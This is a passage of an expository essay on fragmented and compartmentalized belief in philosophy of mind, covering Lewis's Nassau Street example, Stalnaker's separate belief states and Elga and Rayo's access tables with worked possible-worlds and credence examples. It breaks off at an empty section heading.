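# Fragmented and compartmentalized belief in human minds

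## Why contradictory beliefs are a problem for the idea of belief

Someone who knows in biology class that sea cucumbers are animals may assume they are vegetables when reading a restaurant menu. Aronowitz (2023) uses this example in a review of the essay collection *The Fragmented Mind* to introduce fragmentation, the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into separate parts that can represent the world in incompatible ways. Philosophers took up the idea in the early 1980s, when David Lewis described his own contradictory beliefs about a street and a railway in Princeton. Psychologists have since produced similar splits in the laboratory, which they call knowledge partitioning.

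Nobody finds the diner hard to understand. The difficulty lies in the usual philosophical account of belief, which has no room for her.

### What a belief does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it guides action, but only together with other beliefs and desires. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep her dry and minds getting wet. The same belief about rain can therefore lead to different behavior in people with different desires.

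Robert Stalnaker, one of the founders of the fragmentation view, included a link with action in his definition of belief, which Stanley quotes and discusses in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. By this definition, a person believes a claim when she is disposed to do whatever would get her what she wants if the claim and everything else she believes were true. Contradictory beliefs are a problem for this definition because there is no situation in which they are all true, and so none in which to ask what would get her what she wants.

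### Four possible worlds

Philosophers often make this picture precise with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, one that settles every question. The model represents a person's belief state as the set of worlds it leaves open, and she believes a claim when it is true in all of those worlds. A simplified example uses worlds that settle only two questions, whether it is raining and whether Maya's umbrella is torn. Maya wants to stay dry, and she would rather not carry an umbrella for nothing.

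| World | Weather | Umbrella | If Maya takes it | If Maya leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | sound | she stays dry | she gets wet |
| 2 | rain | torn | she gets wet | she gets wet |
| 3 | no rain | sound | she stays dry | she stays dry |
| 4 | no rain | torn | she stays dry | she stays dry |

If Maya has no opinion on either question, all four worlds are open. The belief that it is raining rules out worlds 3 and 4, and the belief that her umbrella is sound rules out worlds 2 and 4. Only world 1 remains, where she will stay dry with the umbrella and get wet without it, so the model predicts that she takes it. If she had believed that it was not raining, only worlds without rain would have remained, and she would have left the umbrella at home.

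Now suppose Maya believes both that it is raining and that it is not. The first belief rules out worlds 3 and 4, the second rules out worlds 1 and 2, and no open worlds remain. She believes a claim when no open world makes it false, so she now believes every claim, including that her umbrella is torn and that Paris is in Peru. Taking the umbrella keeps her dry in every open world, but so does every other action, because there are no open worlds. Her beliefs therefore can't be used to predict what she will do.

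### Closure and adjunction

*Closure* is the rule that whoever believes something also believes whatever it entails. *Adjunction* is the rule that whoever believes P and believes Q also believes "P and Q". Anyone who models a person's beliefs as a single set of possible worlds must accept both rules. If P is true in every world in the set and P entails Q, then Q is too. If P and Q are each true in every world in the set, so is "P and Q".

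Closure is hard to accept even as a claim about people whose beliefs are consistent. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so closure implies that everyone believes all of them. Stanley calls closure under entailment "shockingly at odds with common sense". Closure also implies that people with hidden contradictions among their beliefs hold directly opposed beliefs. Suppose Maya believes that today's match is on. She also believes that it is raining and that rain always cancels the match, but she has never considered these beliefs together. By closure, she already believes that the match is off, so she believes both that it is on and that it is off.

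Adjunction can produce a direct contradiction from a set of beliefs in which no two contradict each other. The standard case is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. In the version in Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025), a historian called Anna believes every claim in her book, but she knows that she is fallible and writes in the preface that at least one of them is false. If the book makes only two claims, that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and that Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the Moon, then Anna believes each claim but also believes that they are not both true. Any two of these three beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. Adjunction combines her beliefs in the two claims into the belief that both are true, which contradicts the preface outright.

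Lai takes the paradox as evidence that an ordinary author's beliefs do not form a single system, but that conclusion seems hasty. If a book makes 200 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that it contains no error is about 13 percent. An author with a single coherent set of probabilities could therefore be nearly certain of each claim and still expect a mistake somewhere. The paradox does challenge adjunction, at least where "belief" means high confidence.

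The two rules cause the most serious problem when combined, because together they imply that anyone with contradictory beliefs believes everything. If someone believes P and also believes not-P, then by adjunction she believes "P and not-P", which in classical logic entails every proposition. (It entails P, and therefore "P or Q". It also entails not-P, which together with "P or Q" entails Q, whatever Q is.) By closure, she then believes every proposition. This argument requires adjunction. Without it, a person can believe P, believe not-P, and draw every consequence of each taken separately, without believing everything.

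### One map for everything

The possible-worlds model as described so far is a version of the *unified picture*, the view that one consistent body of belief guides everything a person does at a given time. Its slogan comes from Frank Ramsey, who described belief as a map by which we steer. Lai finds the same assumption in standard decision theory and in Bayesian epistemology, where a single assignment of probabilities takes the place of the set of worlds. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan says that on this picture all of a person's beliefs are "always on". If a belief explains one thing a person does, it must be available for everything else that person does at that moment.

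Some philosophers keep the single map but let it contain contradictions. They add impossible worlds, in which a contradiction can be true, so that Maya's set need not be empty. Egan replies that this hardly helps, because nobody knows what acting on such a map would look like. It is unclear, for example, what Maya should do to stay dry if it is both raining and not raining. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) ask how someone would manage to wash if she believed that her bathtub both was and was not full of snakes.

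Even if there were an answer, it would not describe how people who contradict themselves behave. The diner calls the sea cucumber an animal in class and orders it as a vegetable at dinner, and each act makes sense by itself. We can't use a single contradictory map to predict which she will do where. Egan concludes that the problem comes from requiring a single map, and that allowing the map to be inconsistent doesn't solve it. His argument is persuasive when people's behavior splits cleanly between situations.

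### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs

*Interpretationism* rules out defending the diner by blaming the model instead of her beliefs. On this view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behavior, assuming the system is rational. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Lewis himself each defended some version of it. Its appeal is easiest to see when nobody can look inside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of an alien called Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever turns out to be in his head.

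An observer can work out what someone believes from her behavior only by assuming that she is rational, meaning that she does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Suppose an observer sees Maya leave the house with an umbrella. She may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that the sun is out and want some shade. The observer can narrow this down by watching her on other days, if he assumes she is rational. Without that assumption, she might just as well believe that the day is mild and gray, want her hands free, and carry the umbrella anyway, and nothing she did could count against any guess about her beliefs and desires.

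For an interpretationist, then, a creature must be somewhat coherent to have beliefs at all. If no coherent assignment of beliefs helped to predict its behavior, it would have no beliefs, rather than many bad ones. The coherence need not be perfect, since the best available interpretation may still have flaws. But an interpreter who insists on one consistent set of beliefs that fits everything a person does will find no such set for the diner. Egan therefore warns interpretationists against requiring a unified set of beliefs, because ordinary people with divided beliefs would then not count as believers.

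### Contradiction, change of mind and information out of reach

Someone who says one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday may have changed her mind rather than hold contradictory beliefs. Egan distinguishes the two cases by asking whether any plausible course of learning leads from her earlier beliefs to her later ones. The diner learned nothing about sea cucumbers between class and dinner, and in the next class she will call them animals again. Even while she sits in class, she would give the other answer if she were reading a menu. Philosophers call this *synchronic inconsistency*, which means holding contradictory beliefs at the same time. Sometimes the conflicting behavior is also simultaneous. Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which Ron, a shrewd chess player, plays an expert game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about theirs, without changing his mind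 back and forth between moves.

People also have information that they cannot reach when they need it. When Egan's character Lucille is asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says that she does not know. When she is asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. No single level of confidence in "Gretl" accounts for both replies, so the unified picture fails here too. Yet the two belief states are consistent. The state behind "I don't know" leaves open worlds where the child is called Gretl and worlds where she is called something else, while the state behind "yes" leaves open only the Gretl worlds. The two sets overlap, and combining them gives Lucille the information she lacked when she was asked for the name. By contrast, a set of worlds with rain and a set of worlds without rain have no member in common, so anyone who tries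 to combine them has to give something up.

Aronowitz objects that the yes-or-no question in the Gretl case supplies the name, so answering it takes less knowledge and a guess is more likely to be right. She is right that some of the difference between Lucille's answers may come from the questions. Another of Egan's cases is less open to this objection. A friend of his was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The television went dark, and the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. If asked at almost any other time, the friend would have said that a computer wouldn't work in a power cut and explained why.

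Egan classifies this as a failure to use what one knows, but it is also close to a contradiction. Going upstairs made sense only if the friend expected the computer to work, and that expectation conflicts with the friend's other beliefs about electricity.

### Dividing the map

Fragmentation theorists respond by dropping the assumption that a person's beliefs form a single map. A *fragment* is a part of a person's belief system that is consistent in itself and guides behavior only in some situations. These theorists assign a person several nonempty sets of possible worlds instead of one, and specify when each set guides what she does. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) writes this out as an access table. Closure and adjunction can both hold inside each fragment, but adjunction fails between fragments, so a belief in one and its denial in another never combine into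 a belief in everything. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, compares the belief system to an atlas in which the diner uses one page in class and another at dinner.

On the *dispositional reading*, which Elga and Rayo adopt, a fragment is only a pattern in what a person is disposed to do, whatever mechanism produces it. A person has two fragments when no single set of beliefs can explain her behavior but two sets can. On the *architectural reading*, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum defend, fragments are real, separately stored structures in memory. A person could then have two fragments that agree on everything, and it makes sense to ask when each formed.

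Either way, we still have to settle whether a person who needs several maps counts as a believer, and how divided she can be before she no longer does. The *fragmentation defence* is the argument that she does count, because each of her fragments is coherent and guides her behavior predictably. Language models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, also give contradictory answers when the question or its setting changes. It is an open question whether the defence, if it works for the diner, also works for them.

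## Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street

Lewis gives a famous example of fragmented belief from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant within 20 degrees. But a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true, although any two of them could.

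Lewis held each of the three beliefs, but he denies that he believed the single claim that all three were true. He says his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. His belief about the street's direction belonged to one fragment and his belief about the railroad's direction to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. When he put the fragments together, he immediately changed his mind and came to think that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

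Lewis doesn't describe anything he did because of these beliefs, so Egan invents some behavior for him. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis where north is, he points across the street. When someone on the train asks him, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. In each place he acts like someone with an ordinary, consistent picture of Princeton, but the two pictures are incompatible.

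### The case as two sets of worlds

The method of the umbrella example also works here if we ignore the 20-degree margin and suppose that the street and the railroad each run either exactly east–west or exactly north–south. That leaves four possible worlds.

| World | Nassau Street | Railroad | Parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east–west | east–west | yes |
| 2 | east–west | north–south | no |
| 3 | north–south | east–west | no |
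| 4 | north–south | north–south | yes |

Nassau Street runs east–west in worlds 1 and 2, the railroad runs north–south in worlds 2 and 4, and the two are parallel in worlds 1 and 4. No world fits all three descriptions, so a single set of worlds representing all of Lewis's beliefs would be empty.

Probabilities don't rescue the single map either, although they helped with the preface paradox. Lewis has only three claims, and at least one of them is false in every world. Coherent probabilities for the three can therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all be above two thirds.

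With two fragments the trouble disappears. Lewis's street fragment contains the beliefs that the street runs east–west and that the lines are parallel, which leaves only world 1 open. His railroad fragment contains the beliefs that the railroad runs north–south and that the lines are parallel, which leaves only world 4. (Realistic fragments would leave open a great many worlds, which agree about these two lines and differ about other things.)

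We need a rule to work out what Lewis believes overall from his fragments. Lewis's own rule is the "some fragment" rule, on which a person believes a claim if at least one of his fragments entails it.

| Claim | Street fragment (world 1) | Railroad fragment (world 4) | Believed on the "some fragment" rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs east–west | true | false | yes |
| The railroad runs north–south | false | true | yes |
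| The two are parallel | true | true | yes |
| All three of these claims are true | false | false | no |
| The street does not run east–west | false | true | yes |
| The railroad does not run north–south | true | false | yes |
| The two are not parallel | false | false | no |

The first four rows show the result Lewis wanted, which is that he believes each of the three claims in at least one fragment and their conjunction in none. The next two rows show an unwelcome consequence. Each fragment contains the belief that the street and the railroad are parallel, so each settles the direction of both, and Lewis also believes the negations of two of his three original claims. This problem would arise even without the simplified directions. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railroad is within 20 degrees of the street, then the railroad is within 40 degrees of east–west and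 can't be roughly north–south.

Lewis accepted this result. He insisted that nothing could really be both true and false, but he saw nothing wrong with a claim's being both true and false *according to* someone's beliefs. Still, the rule is awkward to use. Asked which way Lewis believed the street ran, someone who followed the rule would have to reply that he believed it ran east–west and also believed it didn't. That answer would be less useful for predicting where he would walk than knowing where he was standing. Elga and Rayo reject the rule for their own version of fragmentation.

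A stricter rule would count only what *every* fragment entails. Lewis would then believe that the lines are parallel and have no contradictory beliefs. But he would also have no belief about which way Nassau Street runs, even though he would readily state one if asked there. Lewis regarded this as a legitimate way to speak, but it fails one of his requirements, that anything a person's beliefs explicitly include should count as believed.

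### Why the contradiction does not spread

Lewis told the story as part of a dispute about logic. Some logicians objected to the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything and defended "relevant" logics, in which premises must bear on the conclusion. In these logics, a contradiction about a street entails nothing about Paris. Several of them argued that people need such a logic to reason from inconsistent information without concluding everything. Lewis replied that people can keep classical logic as long as they don't combine premises from different fragments.

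An inference from a single premise can't mix fragments. A fragment that entails the premise also entails whatever follows from it, so closure holds for these inferences. An inference from two premises may take one from each of two fragments that disagree, and its conclusion may then be true in neither. Adjunction, the inference from two claims to their conjunction, fails for this reason. Lewis believed that the street ran east–west and believed that the railroad ran north–south, but no fragment of his beliefs contained both claims. The premises of adjunction are as relevant to its conclusion as premises can be, so Lewis concluded that relevance has nothing to do with how fragmentation keeps a contradiction from spreading.

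The classical argument that a contradiction implies everything would require Lewis to combine beliefs from different fragments. In his street fragment, he believes that Nassau Street runs east–west. From this single premise it follows that either Nassau Street runs east–west or Paris is in Peru, so he believes that too. In his railroad fragment, he believes that Nassau Street does not run east–west. Together, this belief and the "either–or" claim imply that Paris is in Peru. But both halves of the "either–or" claim are false in the railroad fragment, and the other premise is false in the street fragment, so he has no fragment in which to draw the conclusion.

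Another version of the argument has only one premise, the contradiction that the street both does and does not run east–west. Lewis allowed that everything follows from this premise, but the inference is harmless because no consistent fragment entails the premise.

Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment is closed under the whole of classical logic. He admitted that this view "would take some strenuous defending" and didn't defend it. His case against the relevant logicians required only that fragmentation help contain contradictions, since even then adjunction fails. Stalnaker's theory of belief, however, depends on closure inside each fragment.

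### Stalnaker's separate belief states

Robert Stalnaker came to fragmentation because of closure, the principle that anyone who believes P also believes whatever P entails. In *Inquiry* (1984), he took beliefs to be states that explain what a person does, given what she wants. In *The Problem of Deduction*, Stalnaker (2012) applies this account to both the unreflective behavior of dogs and children and deliberate inquiry. He also required a causal link with the world. In a passage quoted in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023), he says that to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true, and because P or something that entails it is true. If P entails Q, a state that occurs only when P is true also occurs only when Q is true. Closure therefore follows from Stalnaker's account of belief, and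 he can't drop it as a flaw in the possible-worlds model.

But people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Stalnaker's first explanation was that someone who seems not to know a mathematical truth doesn't know that a certain *sentence* expresses a truth. That is an ordinary fact about language, which a person can fail to know without violating closure. He saw that this explanation wasn't enough. Suppose a logic student knows that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules of inference never lead from truths to falsehoods. By closure, she would also know that every sentence she could prove in the system expresses a truth. Stalnaker wrote that he himself knew "no such thing."

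Stalnaker's solution was to give one person several belief states. One state may explain how she is disposed to act in one kind of situation, while another explains how she is disposed to act in a different kind. Stalnaker stressed that she need not be switching between them, because she could be in "two stable belief states" at once. Each state is a consistent set of possible worlds, closed under entailment, so it is a fragment on the dispositional reading. Lewis's inconsistency is therefore synchronic, because even while he stands on Nassau Street he is disposed to point along the tracks when on the train.

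In this theory, inference consists of joining belief states. Suppose Maya holds her beliefs that it is raining and that rain always cancels the match in separate fragments. The first fragment leaves open worlds where it rains and the match goes ahead, because it contains no information about how rain affects matches. The second leaves open worlds where it is dry and the match goes ahead. If she joins the fragments, she keeps only the worlds that both leave open, and the match is off in all of them. She has received no news about the weather or the match, but she now has a reason to stay at home. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a University of Tartu thesis that defends Stalnaker, accordingly describes deductive reasoning as the integration of dispositions to act.

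Lewis's fragments can't be joined in this way, because no possible world is compatible with all of them. He had to give up at least one belief, and logic alone didn't determine which. He could have kept both compass directions and decided that the street and the railroad were not parallel. His old beliefs also couldn't have led him to northeast–southwest in particular, since northwest–southeast is just as far from both of the directions he gave up. He must have drawn on something else, perhaps a map, but he doesn't say what. Joining the fragments can therefore explain why he noticed a problem, but not how he arrived at his answer.

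Bjerring and Tang raise a more general objection to Stalnaker's account of inference. Once a person has the premises and the rules of inference in one fragment, closure implies that she believes every conclusion that follows from them, however long the proof. So if she doesn't know a difficult theorem, she must never have had the premises and rules together, which is hard to believe if she is looking at them while she tries to prove it. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post that calls fragmentation promising but crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail when they need seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain the difference.

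One alternative explanation is that a mind is limited in how it processes information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this idea from Stalnaker's example of a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together these results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on that until someone adds a third component that combines them. Stalnaker took the example to support fragmentation. The paper argues that, without the third component, the machine may still have all its information in one undivided state and only lack a part that processes it. The paper also describes a machine that can check whether one formula entails another but can miss a conclusion two steps away, much as people do.

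The objection seems right about long proofs, which suggests that fragmentation explains only some failures of inference. It is weaker against the fragmentation account of Nassau Street. Anyone who brings Lewis's three beliefs to mind together can see the conflict almost immediately, so he is unlikely to have missed it because the inference took too many steps. Lewis's own explanation, that he didn't bring the beliefs to mind together, is better.

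### Does the division explain anything?

This proposal may seem only to repeat the facts. The question was how Lewis could hold three conflicting beliefs, and the answer is that he never used them together. Norby makes this objection to fragmentation in general in *Against fragmentation*.

The division does add something, because the same three beliefs could be divided differently. Suppose someone keeps the two compass directions in one fragment and the belief that the lines are parallel in another. His first fragment leaves open only world 2, where the lines are at right angles, and his second leaves open worlds 1 and 4. Unlike Lewis, he believes that the street runs east–west *and* the railroad north–south, and he sometimes gives directions that assume the lines are at right angles. Neither man ever uses all three beliefs together, so that fact can't explain the differences between them.

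In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience* (1991), Stalnaker considered tying beliefs to questions but decided against it. He wanted a theory for "all kinds of agents", not just for "people who staff information booths" (quoted in Hoek 2022). Hoek's *Questions in Action* does tie beliefs to questions, and extends the idea to action. His rival theory treats a belief as an answer to a particular question and predicts that it will guide a person whenever she faces that question. He objects that beliefs which guide action only on some occasions are too unreliable to explain much. For example, if Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, her belief has to guide her every day.

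Hoek's idea suggests that Lewis had steady answers to three questions, one about the street, one about the railroad and one about how they relate. Suppose someone asks him on the train which way Nassau Street runs. If he has a steady answer, he says east–west, as he would anywhere else. If he has Lewis's two fragments, he says north–south, because on the train he takes the tracks to run north–south and the street to be parallel to them. An observer could check which answer he gives, so the two-fragment account is more than a restatement. Nobody seems to have asked Lewis at the time, and Egan's account of his behavior is invented. The story shows what a divided mind would be like, but it is weak evidence that Lewis had one. Experiments on spatial memory are a better place to look for evidence of divided minds.

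Neither Lewis nor Stalnaker explains why Lewis's beliefs were divided. Lewis says only that something about how a person stores or uses his beliefs keeps them from all appearing at once. He could fairly reply that he was answering a question about logic, and that his answer only requires the beliefs to stay apart. Stalnaker could reply that a belief state is a disposition, and that a disposition can explain what someone does even if we don't know what produced it. That reply supports using fragments to explain why Lewis points one way on the street and another way on the train, but it doesn't explain how he came to have those two dispositions or why he went so long without comparing them.

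The two sets of worlds don't fully describe even Lewis's dispositions. Egan imagines a counterpart of Lewis who has the same two fragments but uses each in the other's place. On the train he takes the street and the railroad to run east–west, and on Nassau Street he takes both to run north–south. He and Lewis would point in different directions in both places. To tell them apart, we also have to record which fragment guides which behavior, and in which situations.

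## Elga and Rayo's access tables for a forgetful neighbour and a confused witness

An access table pairs each elicitation condition, meaning a question, task or situation that calls for information, with the information a person can use in it. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with telephone directories from the early 1980s. An ordinary phone book lists people by name, and a reverse phone book has the same listings ordered by number. Hackers prized the reverse phone book because, when they wanted to trick someone at a certain number, they could find her name in seconds and use it to win her trust. With an ordinary phone book, they would have had to search hundreds of pages to find it.

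### Jack's neighbor

Human memory also often works in only one direction. Jack occasionally sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't recall her name. He could therefore deliver a letter addressed to her by name, but he couldn't call out her name at her door.

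The case resembles Egan's story about Lucille and the name "Gretl". But Aronowitz's objection that a yes-or-no question reveals the answer does not apply here, because each of Jack's questions supplies half of the fact and asks for the other half.

| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| He has a name and needs the apartment number | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
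| He has an apartment number and needs the name | Nothing relevant |

We can predict what Jack will do from the table and what he wants. The table doesn't show how his memory stores the fact, or whether he stored it in that form. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to people who order a book and care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one on demand.

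Jack is hard to describe without mentioning conditions. We might say that he has no belief about who lives in 23-H until a question about Beatrice Ogden prompts him to form one, but Elga and Rayo ask what about him beforehand made the answer come so easily. If the reply is "nothing", then his memories are no part of his state of mind. If the reply is that he had a memory, which became a belief when he recalled it, we still have to say which memories he can recall in which conditions, and that amounts to an access table.

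### The "dreamt" puzzle

Elga and Rayo also use the puzzle "Is there an English word that ends in 'mt'?" People who can spell the answer, "dreamt", often have to think before they find it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have replied that they knew that already. On Elga and Rayo's account, these people could use the information to spell the word, but not to find a word with that ending. Solving the puzzle makes the same information available in a new condition. Some philosophers would say that the solver also learns something new, but Elga and Rayo doubt it.

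Stalnaker's account of inference as the joining of belief states doesn't fit this case, because the solver doesn't need a second premise from another fragment. The fact that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling entails by itself that some word ends in "mt". By Lewis's "some fragment" rule, the solver believed all along that there was such a word, which may be true but doesn't explain why she was stuck.

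### Two confused witnesses

Jack lacks information in one condition that he has in another, but his two rows don't contradict each other. The rows for Elga and Rayo's next character, a crime witness, do contradict each other. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from lineups, but when she works with a police sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a fat face without a beard.

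Suppose the witness is sitting at home, not thinking about the crime. Does she believe that the perpetrator had a beard? Elga and Rayo go through the obvious answers.

| Description of the witness | What it predicts at a lineup | What it predicts with the artist |
|---|---|---|
| She believes he had a beard | a bearded man (right) | a bearded face (wrong) |
| She disbelieves it | a beardless man (wrong) | a beardless face (right) |
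| She is unsure | hesitation (wrong) | hesitation (wrong) |
| She believes both | no definite choice | no definite choice |

"Believes both" describes the confused witness, but it also describes Elga and Rayo's swapped witness, who picks beardless men out of lineups and describes a bearded man to the artist. Calling each of them "confused about the beard" has the same defect, as does a bare list of Lewis's two fragments, which fits Egan's swapped Lewis equally well. The two witnesses' access tables, set side by side here, do distinguish them.

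| Elicitation condition | Original witness | Swapped witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the perpetrator from a lineup | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping an artist draw him | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Both witnesses are invented, but Elga and Rayo also cite a real patient, D.F., who had lost much of her ability to recognize things by sight. She was very poor at describing or demonstrating the angle of a slot, yet could post a card through it without error. Her case shows that a condition may have to specify the action as well as the question. Like Jack, however, she lacks information in one row rather than having contradictory information in two.

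The case of cyclists is more like that of the witnesses. To turn right, a competent cyclist typically begins by steering left, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn. Someone could object that steering is a skill and involves no belief about which way to steer. That objection doesn't apply to the witnesses, who are deliberately trying to identify the same man on both occasions.

### Choosing by the current row

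So far the rows have contained plain information, but Elga and Rayo prefer to fill them with credences. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a *credence function* assigns one to every claim. Under their decision rule, the rational act in condition c is the one with the highest expected utility according to the credence function on row c. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will result.

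This example applies the rule to the witnesses, using invented numbers. The original witness has a credence of 0.9 that the perpetrator had a beard when she looks at a lineup, and 0.1 when she works with the artist. The swapped witness has a credence of 0.1 at the lineup and 0.9 with the artist. In both conditions, they can choose a bearded face, choose the same face without the beard, or say "I'm not sure". Both value a correct choice at 10, a mistake at −20 and an admission of doubt at 0. For the original witness at the lineup, choosing the bearded face therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

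| Act | Credence in a beard: 0.9 | Credence in a beard: 0.1 | Credence in a beard: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the bearded face | 7 | −17 | −5 |
| Choose the beardless face | −17 | 7 | −5 |
| Say "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original witness picks the bearded man at the lineup but describes a beardless face to the artist. The swapped witness does the reverse. With these values, choosing the bearded face beats saying "I'm not sure" only if the credence in a beard is above two thirds, and choosing the beardless face does so only if that credence is below one third. No single credence can therefore produce both choices. Averaging the rows doesn't help, because it gives both witnesses a credence of 0.5, and each would then say "I'm not sure" in both situations.

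The rule takes for granted whatever information a person is using. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, gives the example of a parent who has promised to collect the children from school. Under the rule, the parent should keep working while not thinking of the promise, but the parent ought to have had it in mind. Similarly, the witness chooses rationally under the rule both at the lineup and with the artist, although the two faces can't both be right. The rule works better for predicting what she will do than as a full standard of what she ought to do.

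### Reasoning from one row to the next

Elga and Rayo can also use the tables to model people who miss consequences of what they know. Under ordinary decision theory's version of closure, if P entails Q, a person's credence in Q must be at least as high as her credence in P. Bjerring and Tang give the example of Andrew Wiles, who was certain of the axioms of arithmetic but not always certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers that he proved in the 1990s.

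Yet it seems reasonable to demand some coherence. A person who understands "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But requiring her credences to respect *obvious* entailments also requires them to respect any entailment that can be proved in obvious steps, no matter how long the proof. If her credence never falls from one step to the next, it can't fall between the premise and the conclusion.

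In their 2022 paper *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience*, Elga and Rayo give one person a family of credence functions, one for each condition, and test each function separately. Each test involves only the sentences at the front of her mind in that condition, which they call the salient sentences. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that an entailment counts as obvious in a condition if it follows from the meanings of words such as "and" and "not" as applied to the salient sentences.

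Suppose the salient sentences are "it is sunny" and "it is windy and raining". A logically competent person must be at least as confident in each of these as in the longer sentence that joins them. She needn't yet be as confident in "it is raining", because she isn't attending to that sentence by itself. (Each credence function is still fully coherent over possible worlds. As in Stalnaker's account, what she may fail to know is whether a given sentence expresses a truth.)

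Access tables also give a model of thinking. Each step in a chain of thought makes new sentences salient and so puts the thinker in a new condition, so what she attends to determines which entailments she can use next. In Egan's summary of the model, a thinker who sees a new entailment adds it to the row she is using and then to all her other rows. He thinks updating all the other rows is too demanding, and the "dreamt" puzzle suggests he is right. Someone who solves it today has still solved it, though she may well be stuck again next year. Egan also complains that the test of competence is pass or fail and that everybody he knows fails it, including some sophisticated logicians. He suggests a graded test instead.

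Bjerring and Tang's objection to Stalnaker, that a single fragment already contains too much logic, also applies to each row of these tables. Suppose a student has two true sentences, A and B, in mind and knows the general rule that joining two truths with "and" produces a truth. "A and B" is true in every world her row leaves open. The rule holds for all sentences in those worlds, so "B and (A and B)" is also true in them, and so is everything else she could reach by using the rule again. The same argument applies to rules that lead to very hard theorems. Elga and Rayo could reply that the longer sentences aren't salient, but the student is already attending to all their parts and to the rule. They could deny that a single row ever contains a general rule of inference, but logic students seem to learn such rules in their first year. They could also say that the student lacks the hard theorem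 in her *other* rows, but there would still be one condition in which she could state it at once. This is a serious problem for the model of logical thought, but it doesn't affect the tables for Jack and the witnesses, which don't depend on long proofs.

### Norby's charge of triviality

Norby objects that talk of fragments only restates what people do, and this objection applies to Elga and Rayo's access tables too. His example is a man, Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict in the same way as Lewis's. Norby accepts that Magellan doesn't simply behave as if all his beliefs were true, but he denies that fragments help explain why.

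Norby begins by asking what fragments are, psychologically. They don't seem to match the divisions psychologists find in memory. Whether someone retrieves a memory depends on how recently and how often she has used it, and on whether something around her prompts it. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may be able to when she sees the letters "Sal". A prompt like this can bring back one memory but not another from the same memory system. He imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. Many psychologists think that people store facts about animals in a system of their own, so all three beliefs may be stored there. A picture of an octopus could still bring some of them to mind without the others.

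If fragments are only a useful way to model what people do, Norby asks for a general law connecting them to behavior. He considers the law that if you believe P, then whenever the fragment containing that belief is active, you are disposed to act as if P is true. He objects that calling a fragment "active" just means that it guides what you do, so the law amounts to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if P is true, you are disposed to act as if P is true. We could make the law informative by listing the actual circumstances in which people use each belief, but he argues that we could then predict behavior from the list alone and drop the fragments.

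Under a weaker law, someone who believes P will act as if P is true in *some* circumstances. This isn't trivial, but it also holds for attitudes other than belief. Norby takes an example from Stalnaker. Someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you don't correct him and go on talking as if it were. You act as if the tooth is gold in one circumstance without believing it. Norby says a theory of belief should be able to distinguish the two attitudes.

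Egan raises a related worry in his comments, that some way of pairing information with situations will always match whatever a person does. Suppose a witness picks a bearded man on Monday, a beardless man on Tuesday and a bearded man on Wednesday. An access table with a separate row for each day fits her choices perfectly but doesn't predict her choice on Thursday. Elga and Rayo mention that a person's values might also vary from row to row, which would make it even easier to fit any behaviour.

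### How finely to divide the conditions

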